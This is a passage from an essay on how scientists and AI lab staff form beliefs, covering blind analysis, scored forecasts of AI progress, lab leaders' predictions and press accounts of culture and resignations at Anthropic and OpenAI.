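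Blinding can also improve review. According to Roodman, BaBar, another large physics collaboration, doubted the method at first but later made it standard. Its internal reviewers often examine an analysis and ask for changes before anyone knows the result, so whether they like the result cannot affect how strictly they review it.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* (2015) that other sciences should adopt blind analysis. Besides filtering out bias, they wrote, it makes researchers consider the opposite of what they expect and exposes them to patterns they did not anticipate. They acknowledged that the disguise has to leave enough of the data intact for a proper analysis, and that researchers have little incentive to adopt a method that makes it harder to get the results they want. Blinding also takes time, some of it spent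 looking at fake data, according to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*.

It is uncertain how much blind analysis improves accuracy, and MacCoun and Perlmutter themselves wanted researchers to test it. The nearest figure comes from biology and concerns a different practice, in which people record data without knowing which group a subject belongs to. LabOnline's *Call for more blind data recording* (2015) reports a comparison of 83 pairs of papers on similar topics, in which experiments without blinding found effects 27% stronger on average. The experimenters chose whether to blind, so other differences between the papers may explain part of the gap.

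A hidden offset also doesn't protect against a false assumption that everyone shares. Millikan could have blinded his analysis perfectly and still used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Blinding is hardest in searches for new particles, where nobody knows in advance which part of the data to hide. Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

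Blinding governs what a team does with its own data, but doesn't affect who gets to question a field's assumptions. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the small research fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. The timing of such a death has little to do with the state of the evidence, so if a field changes direction afterwards, the leader's presence had probably been holding that change back.

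After a leader died, former collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the leader published about 8% more. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many came from scientists who had not been active in the field before. Few of the leaders had been able to block rivals directly by editing journals or reviewing grants. Outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice, perhaps because they expected a poor reception. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the leader's collaborators were a close-knit group or still controlled funding and journals.

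The 8% increase is modest, and highly cited papers aren't necessarily correct. Some outsiders may have stayed away earlier because the leader was right and doing the work well. Still, the study suggests that a lack of challengers is only weak evidence that a view is correct. If few people publicly dispute a lab's view of its own subject, critics may have found nothing wrong with it, or they may have decided that arguing wasn't worth the trouble.

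### From constants to AI forecasts

Selective checking could easily affect the measurements behind AI forecasts. Suppose a lab tests a new model and the score is well below the trend. The team looks for a bug, finds and removes some broken test questions, and the score goes up. If the first score had been on the trend, nobody would have looked, and the broken questions would have stayed in the test. Over several models, progress would look smoother and more predictable than it was. A lab could guard against this by hiding the scores or model names from the team until it has decided which questions to exclude. The same precaution would also help when staff judge their own models.

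Overconfidence also carries over to forecasts, where it is probably worse than in physics. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe work that fitted the same error model to several kinds of data. If people judged their uncertainty correctly and errors followed a normal distribution, about 5% of values would fall more than two standard deviations from the estimate. The fitted figure was about 25% for physical measurements and almost 50% for projections of population and energy use. The energy forecasters had not said how likely their ranges were to contain the true value, so the researchers assumed 68%, and the exact figure depends on that assumption. Forecasts of 1990 energy demand made in 1987 were generally closer than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were just as large relative to the stated uncertainty. AI forecasters could likewise become more accurate as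 a date approaches without becoming better calibrated.

The speed of light did not change between 1941 and 1950, so when the accepted value moved by 16 kilometres per second, physicists knew that the earlier value had been wrong. AI forecasts, however, are about something that is still developing. If a lab's staff expected some ability in 2040 and now expect it in 2029, they may have drifted or they may have responded sensibly to better models, and the change in date alone doesn't show which. No one can measure the arrival of AGI several times by different methods and compare the results, either.

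A forecaster's judgment also has no separate result to which a computer could add an offset. A lab can instead hide the accepted value by asking staff to write down their forecasts before they see anyone else's. That would keep them from adjusting their numbers to match, but it wouldn't undo the views they had already absorbed from years of talking to each other. Errors in forecasts about next year's models can at least become as obvious as the errors in the radar distances did, while errors in a forecast for 2050 won't show until much later.

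## Forecasts of AI progress scored against what happened

Since 2022, several groups have made dated, numerical forecasts of AI progress, and enough of those dates have passed to show who came closest. Most of the forecasters were outside specialists, superforecasters or company heads speaking in public. Hardly any were lab staff answering in private, so the scores are only an indirect test of what people in the labs know.

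### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. In the tournament, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

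Four of these questions concerned AI's results on tests of ability. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
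| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. The questions in the first four rows are not independent, because language models were improving at many things at once and anyone who underestimated that trend would have missed on all four. Multiplying the four ratios, which makes the results about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters', therefore overstates the evidence for the experts. If the questions amount to a single test, the ratio is closer to three.

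On climate technology, the experts' optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more of the technology than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from enthusiasm for their own subject, in a period when optimistic AI forecasts happened to be more accurate.

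Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat continuing the trend. So an insider who claims private knowledge of AI progress should have to forecast more accurately than both the superforecasters and a simple extrapolation of public data.

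The tournament also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasts of the next year's benchmark results therefore gave no reason to trust a participant's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, whether high or low.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing high school essays or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged that, overall, the researchers had got the pace "just right".

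Researchers' longer-range forecasts have been much less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, describes two surveys, from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their minds. But a forecast that moves by 48 years in one year cannot have been based on much evidence. According to the review, asking about the same event in different ways can also shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

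Crowds of amateur and professional forecasters didn't clearly do better. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, only narrowly beat chance in a tournament on AI progress. Most of the tournament's questions closed before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of how the site has done since.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

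The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025 and will continue it until 2028. Every month, it surveys 339 experts, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists usually give a range as well as a central estimate, so the institute can check their confidence as well as their accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total spread in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert forecast therefore doesn't show how widely the experts disagree.

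Some of the panel's forecasts expected much slower progress than occurred. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The public's median forecast was 50%, and fewer than a quarter of the experts expected 90% or more. According to Todd, AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

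LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, gave a similar result. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had. Ability therefore probably rose less than the score did, but the model still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

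In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AI's "time horizon", as measured by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

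A median forecast should be too low about half the time, so a few misses in one direction do not show that the panel is badly calibrated. But these misses were large, and people who expected fast progress made them too. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more bullish than most of its members. Three of Todd's five forecasts came out within the stated ranges, and the other two were much too slow. Todd attributes the misses to two mistakes, which others may also have made. The first was expecting the faster progress since 2024 to slow partway back to the older trend. The second was misjudging how scores rise. Todd says that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so steady progress looks slow at first and then sudden.

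The panel's forecast for AGI is much harder to check. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the often-quoted date of 2050 is a little earlier than the panel's full forecast implies.

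### A dispute about what the panel had forecast

One of LEAP's best-known results does not mean what the institute first reported. The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each as the best match for reality. The white paper originally presented the average answers as probabilities, with 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, and used the 23% to contrast the panel with lab leaders.

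Readers on an online forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that opinion in 2030 will be divided, with 23% choosing "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both could answer 23%, although the first thinks a clear case of rapid progress is almost impossible. One of the paper's authors defended the original presentation, but in December 2025 the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

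Readers also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, with AI able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The author who had defended the original presentation replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. Answers to the AGI question still show that the panel expects slower progress than the labs do, but the 23% is poor evidence of how much slower.

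### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

In August and September 2025 the panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts put the probability at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

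On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

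The panel's early forecasts were better than this makes them look. The question resolves only when the Clay institute accepts a solution, which its rules don't allow until at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that this requirement nearly ruled out 2027. The only earlier solution took seven years to win a prize. So someone who gave 2% for 2027, as Mayland did, may still have expected a proof quite soon.

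The rule doesn't excuse the forecasts for 2040, because it takes up little of a fifteen-year period. The median expert still thought there was a 40% chance that no AI solution would be recognised by then. Many of those who gave an AI solution a low probability wrote that such problems need deep new concepts, and that current kinds of AI could not produce them.

Other forecasts also gave dates that were too late. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. On Metaculus, the 17 people who answered *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability …* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. The Metaculus question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal and an AI working independently, whereas Alpöge guided much of the work on the Riemann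 hypothesis.

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company was working with mathematicians and was "close to solving" one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press coverage later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids. Panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis's statement as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One panellist instead cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Mayland, who thought the question depended largely on how seriously to take Hassabis, gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

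Hassabis's forecast was much closer than that of the Clay institute's president. Todd dates AI's first solution of a Millennium problem to September 2026, about twenty months after Hassabis spoke, but OpenAI solved it, not DeepMind. Hassabis may have known that the methods were nearly good enough. Or he may have been too confident about DeepMind's project, and right about the timing because the whole field was advancing.

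### Lab leaders' dated predictions

Company heads seldom state probabilities, and no event could refute some of their best-known remarks. For example, Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that systems that point to AGI are "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The following predictions were more definite.

| Date | Who | Prediction | Result |
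|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | "increasingly likely" that AI will exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | In 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" | Disputed |
| January 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A Millennium problem within "a year or year and a half" | OpenAI solved one after about 20 months |
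| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | Late |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Still open in December 2026 |

Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code has been graded the most carefully. He added that after a year AI might be "writing essentially all of the code", though programmers would still specify what they wanted. In October 2025 he said the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when the interviewer asked again, that it was true on many teams.

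Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disagrees. After talking to Anthropic staff, its author estimated that AI was writing about half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting all useful code, including single-use scripts, would bring the company's figure closer to 90%, but few listeners would have understood the prediction that way. The author expected the 90% mark to take between nine and fifteen months in total. If Amodei meant there was about a 65% chance of reaching it within six months, as the author interprets the remark, the miss gives a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

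The author objected more to how Amodei described the result than to the missed forecast. An Anthropic employee had also told a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which the author considers false. The employee may have got the figure from Amodei or from a team where it was true. In either case, an outsider who heard both claims would have had less confirmation than the two seemed to provide.

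By March 2026, Amodei's prediction looked better. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved it for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that although he had not been exactly right, his main mistake was oversimplifying.

Whether Altman's prediction came true depends on what counts as joining the workforce. General-purpose agents that book trips or order food found few users in 2025, but programmers took up coding agents quickly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, marks Altman's prediction as missed, along with those of Musk and Amodei. By September 2026, it had marked only one of five settled predictions as correct. This is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

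Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is the most important one still open. The company made it in a submission to the White House, which is more official than a remark in an interview. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official date, as far as its author knows. The submission defines powerful AI partly as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that AI has reached this level in mathematics, but the forecast also requires AI to reach it in most other disciplines.

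According to Todd's October 2026 comparison, assuming that what the leaders predicted in six months would take six to eighteen would have worked fairly well. The predictions about code and the Millennium problem both fit that range of one to three times the predicted time. AI passed the panel's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath in less than a quarter of the time the panel had allowed. In these examples, the leaders' predictions were too early by a smaller factor than the panel's were too late, but the examples are few and not a random sample.

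### AI 2027 and other forecasts of fast progress

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario describing month by month how AI might automate AI research and then far surpass humans during 2027. Many people thought its timeline was absurdly fast. The scenario contained so many numbers that its authors could later check it in detail.

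Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured how fast each quantity had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. For example, in the scenario, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. The actual valuation reached $500 billion in October, so it rose at about a third of the predicted pace. Combining all the quantities, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in. At 65%, developments that the scenario placed a year away take about 18 months, and at 75% they take 16.

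The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower result, which was less flattering to them. They also found that coding time horizons had followed the central path of their model almost exactly, but had moved at only 66% of the pace of a line in their published graph, which contained an error.

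Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction for 2025, and Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But the speedup of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup.

In a larger test, 421 people made forecasts for 2025 in a survey by AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the organisation behind AI 2027. The forecasters were mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

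| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
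| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These people forecast benchmarks well, even though most of them belonged to a community that an outsider might suspect of belief drift, since its members read the same authors and share an alarming view of the future. They seem to have relied mostly on public information, which weakens the argument that one has to work in a lab to see how fast AI is improving.

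In the survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. For instance, some of those with later dates may have thought that passing tests is a poor guide to doing a job.

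### Whether outsiders have moved toward the labs

LEAP has repeatedly asked forecasters how important AI will be in 2040. Their answers give a rough test of whether outsiders move toward the labs' views as private evidence becomes public. The question uses a ten-level scale, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth waves.

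| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters' estimates started lower than the experts' and moved about twice as far, which halved the gap between the two groups. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AGI is 2047, against the experts' 2050, and they expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, against the experts' 2030. In 2022, superforecasters were much more doubtful about AI than the experts were.

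Between the two surveys, AI beat several of the panel's own forecasts. People who regularly check their predictions would be expected to respond to that. Members of the public heard much the same talk from company leaders, and their average barely moved. This fits an explanation based on evidence better than one based on mood. But experts and superforecasters also spend more time with people who know lab staff, so they were more exposed to the mood at the labs. Two surveys nine months apart cannot show which result, if any, changed someone's mind.

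The changes were also modest, with about three-quarters of the participants staying within one level of their first answer. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast Nobel-level AI by early 2027, and much of what the company then knew privately must have become public by spring 2026. Yet the panel's median date for AGI, on its stricter definition, was still more than twenty years later. Most outsiders who have seen the newer models still don't draw the labs' conclusion.

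### Whether the leaders knew more

Someone who always predicts fast progress would have beaten the superforecasters on most of the technical questions above, so the leaders' successes alone don't show that they knew more. The leaders did less well on questions where predicting fast progress was wrong, giving dates that were too early for AI surpassing any human and for AI writing nearly all code. In the table of leaders' statements, no one predicted that something would take longer than outsiders thought. A lab that had privately tried an approach and seen it fail would be well placed to make such a forecast, but would have little reason to announce it.

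People who expect fast progress have also been more accurate about AI's abilities than about its effect on the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that runs until 2030. Revenue is an exception, because forecasters repeatedly underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. The record so far therefore doesn't show that the labs are wrong about economics in general.

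LEAP provides a rough check on whether working in the industry changes people's forecasts. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers on questions about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. If private knowledge mattered much, the industry group should have stood out. However, only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the group average could have hidden a difference between their forecasts and everyone else's.

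Leaders also tailor their public statements to their audience. Amodei made the prediction about code at a foreign policy institute, and Anthropic sent its forecast to a government that was deciding what to do about AI. Fortune reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing that helps justify enormous investments. Leaders may privately expect progress to come later than they say in public, or sooner if they worry about sounding mad. Errors in leaders' public forecasts are therefore weak evidence about what their engineers believe.

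Anthropic's August 2026 survey asked ordinary staff and the public largely the same questions, but those about 2030 will take years to settle. Redwood Research has asked Anthropic for predictions three to twelve months ahead, with clear criteria for judging whether they came true. It suggests forecasts such as which programming tasks AI will do unaided. If lab staff recorded such forecasts privately, and LEAP's panellists answered the same questions on the same day, a year would be enough to produce the first direct scores.

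## Accounts of belief and culture inside AI labs

Without scored private forecasts, the evidence on how lab staff form their beliefs comes mostly from journalism, a few internal documents and public statements by people who have resigned. The most detailed accounts are about Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI.

In November 2026 the Washington Post published *Inside an AI prophet's secretive visions for humanity's future*, a report on Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes it at length. Amodei leads his staff with essays, long Slack memos, and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". According to the Post, people at the company treat several beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States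 must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious.

A person could easily hold one of these beliefs without the others. Staff who hold all three may have reasoned their way to each, or may have picked them up from the same speaker. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model of persuasion bias, opinions on separate issues become correlated in this way, and a person everyone hears regularly gains more influence than their evidence justifies. Amodei is well placed to have that influence, though he may also know more than most of his audience.

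The Post based its account on interviews with over a dozen people who know Anthropic's culture, including current and former employees. More than 1,300 staff answered the company's August survey, so the interviews show that some insiders see the culture this way, but not how common that view is. Some interviewees withheld their names for fear of retaliation, so readers can't tell whether they had a grievance. Some may also have already spoken publicly, in which case two accounts that seem to confirm each other could come from one person. The survey is better evidence than the interviews that staff agree about AI's future, but it doesn't show how they came to agree.

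The Post cites a 2022 memo from court records in which Amodei told colleagues there was a 20% to 30% chance that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". He has since put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an investigation by The Information. He wrote the memo for colleagues before Anthropic had released a product, so his warnings are hard to dismiss as advertising. But his estimate has hardly moved through several years of rapid progress. Good and bad news may have balanced out, or the news may have had little effect on his estimate.

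The Information also reported that Amodei seldom takes advice from outside a small circle. One investor called him more of a religious leader than a chief executive, and others complained that he ignored even experienced technology executives. These complaints were mainly about business. When someone at a private meeting suggested a campaign about AI's benefits for drug discovery, Amodei refused because he thought the stakes were existential this time. Rejecting a marketing plan doesn't show that he ignores arguments about AI.

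The passages that Slashdot quotes include no reply from Anthropic. Amodei had addressed a similar charge in January, when *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) warned against "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way", but he was criticising other people's alarmism, not his own company. Anthropic is still called a cult, for example in the title of *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026), but the label doesn't help to establish whether its staff are wrong.

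### Hiring

Anthropic gave recruits a "culture interview", even for back-office and policy jobs, according to former employees and an archived copy of its careers page from 2022. A hiring manager described it to one unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", in a text message that the Post saw.

This is good evidence that Anthropic chose people partly for their attitudes, and even a mild preference can compound the effects of who applies and who stays. But many employers look for people who will fit in, and the quoted evidence doesn't include what interviewers asked or how many candidates they rejected. A candidate who expected slow progress but took safety seriously might have passed easily.

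The evidence for selection is stronger for Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI together at the end of 2020. 赵's *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, another Chinese account of The Information's investigation, quotes someone who was often in contact with them at the time. According to this person, fear of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had united the founders, and they spoke of him as someone who would end the world. The founders therefore agreed on the danger before Anthropic existed, so their original agreement cannot have come from working there.

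### Resignations

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his posts. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

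Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

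Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that competitive pressure would lead it to do so. He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. This is the most direct description of belief drift by anyone who left. Staff at several companies could each believe that theirs was the only responsible one, and at most one group would be right. Coxon's view of Anthropic is limited because he had worked there for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

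David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit the company and wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also criticised the optimistic assumption that problems can be sorted out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as AI becomes more capable. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he wants labs to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

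If Robinson is right, OpenAI's experience could be making its staff complacent. Each failure they fix would make the next one seem fixable too, although they would not yet have faced one they couldn't fix. Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. In a workforce this new, hiring can quickly change the prevailing opinion even if no one changes their mind.

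Coxon and Robinson accept that AI is becoming more powerful, as did some of those who left OpenAI earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of AI 2027, thought the company was "fairly close" to AGI but unprepared for it. Miles Brundage wrote on leaving that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. These people share many of their former colleagues' beliefs about AI's progress but disagree with them about what the labs should do.

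Former employees' agreement that AI is progressing fast is weaker evidence than it may appear. People who leave a lab have less reason to exaggerate, but they keep the opinions they formed there. Public resignations also come mainly from people who are alarmed. An engineer who decided that AGI was fifty years away would have no reason to warn the world and might simply take another job.

Resignations can also make the remaining staff more alike. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to resign. If many did, those who stayed would be more united in thinking it is right to keep building. The share of staff who expect fast progress might hardly change, since many of those leaving would expect it too. Bengio may still be right that people who care about safety should leave, but if they do,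 outsiders should put less weight on the remaining staff's agreement about safety.

Resignation letters show which beliefs led some people to quit, but not how many colleagues shared them. Their purposes also vary. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in early 2026, wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that the resignation letter was meant as an honest goodbye and that its wide circulation was a surprise. CNN (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher resigned in February over the company's advertising strategy. That issue has little to do with when AGI will arrive.

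### Shares and reputation

Lab employees have a strong financial reason to believe in rapid progress, because their shares are worth more if it happens. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic's stock market valuation could approach $2 trillion. The company listed its shares that November.

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Economists used a similar test of sincerity when they studied the homes that bankers bought before the financial crisis. Coxon passes it fairly well, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Axios notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, resigned over safety after years of work. Their shares had presumably vested by then, so leaving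 probably cost them less.

It is less clear how money affects beliefs about danger. Some sceptics think the labs talk about catastrophe to make their products seem all-powerful. Safety can also help sales in a more ordinary way, because the steps Anthropic takes against catastrophic risks also make its models more reliable, which business customers value (Fortune, 2026). Fortune described Amodei's essay as partly a marketing message, but did not think this made him insincere.

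Still, it is hard to see how Hubinger's estimate would help Anthropic's share price. Hubinger published it two months before the company's listing, in the same week Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, which is the opposite of what the marketing explanation predicts. But Coxon was reporting private conversations, which nobody else can check.

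Researchers outside the labs were also already worried. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI. So Hubinger's concern can't come purely from Anthropic's shares or its hiring. But Hubinger's estimate is considerably more pessimistic than the similar percentages suggest, because it covers only the next ten years, while the survey's question had no deadline.

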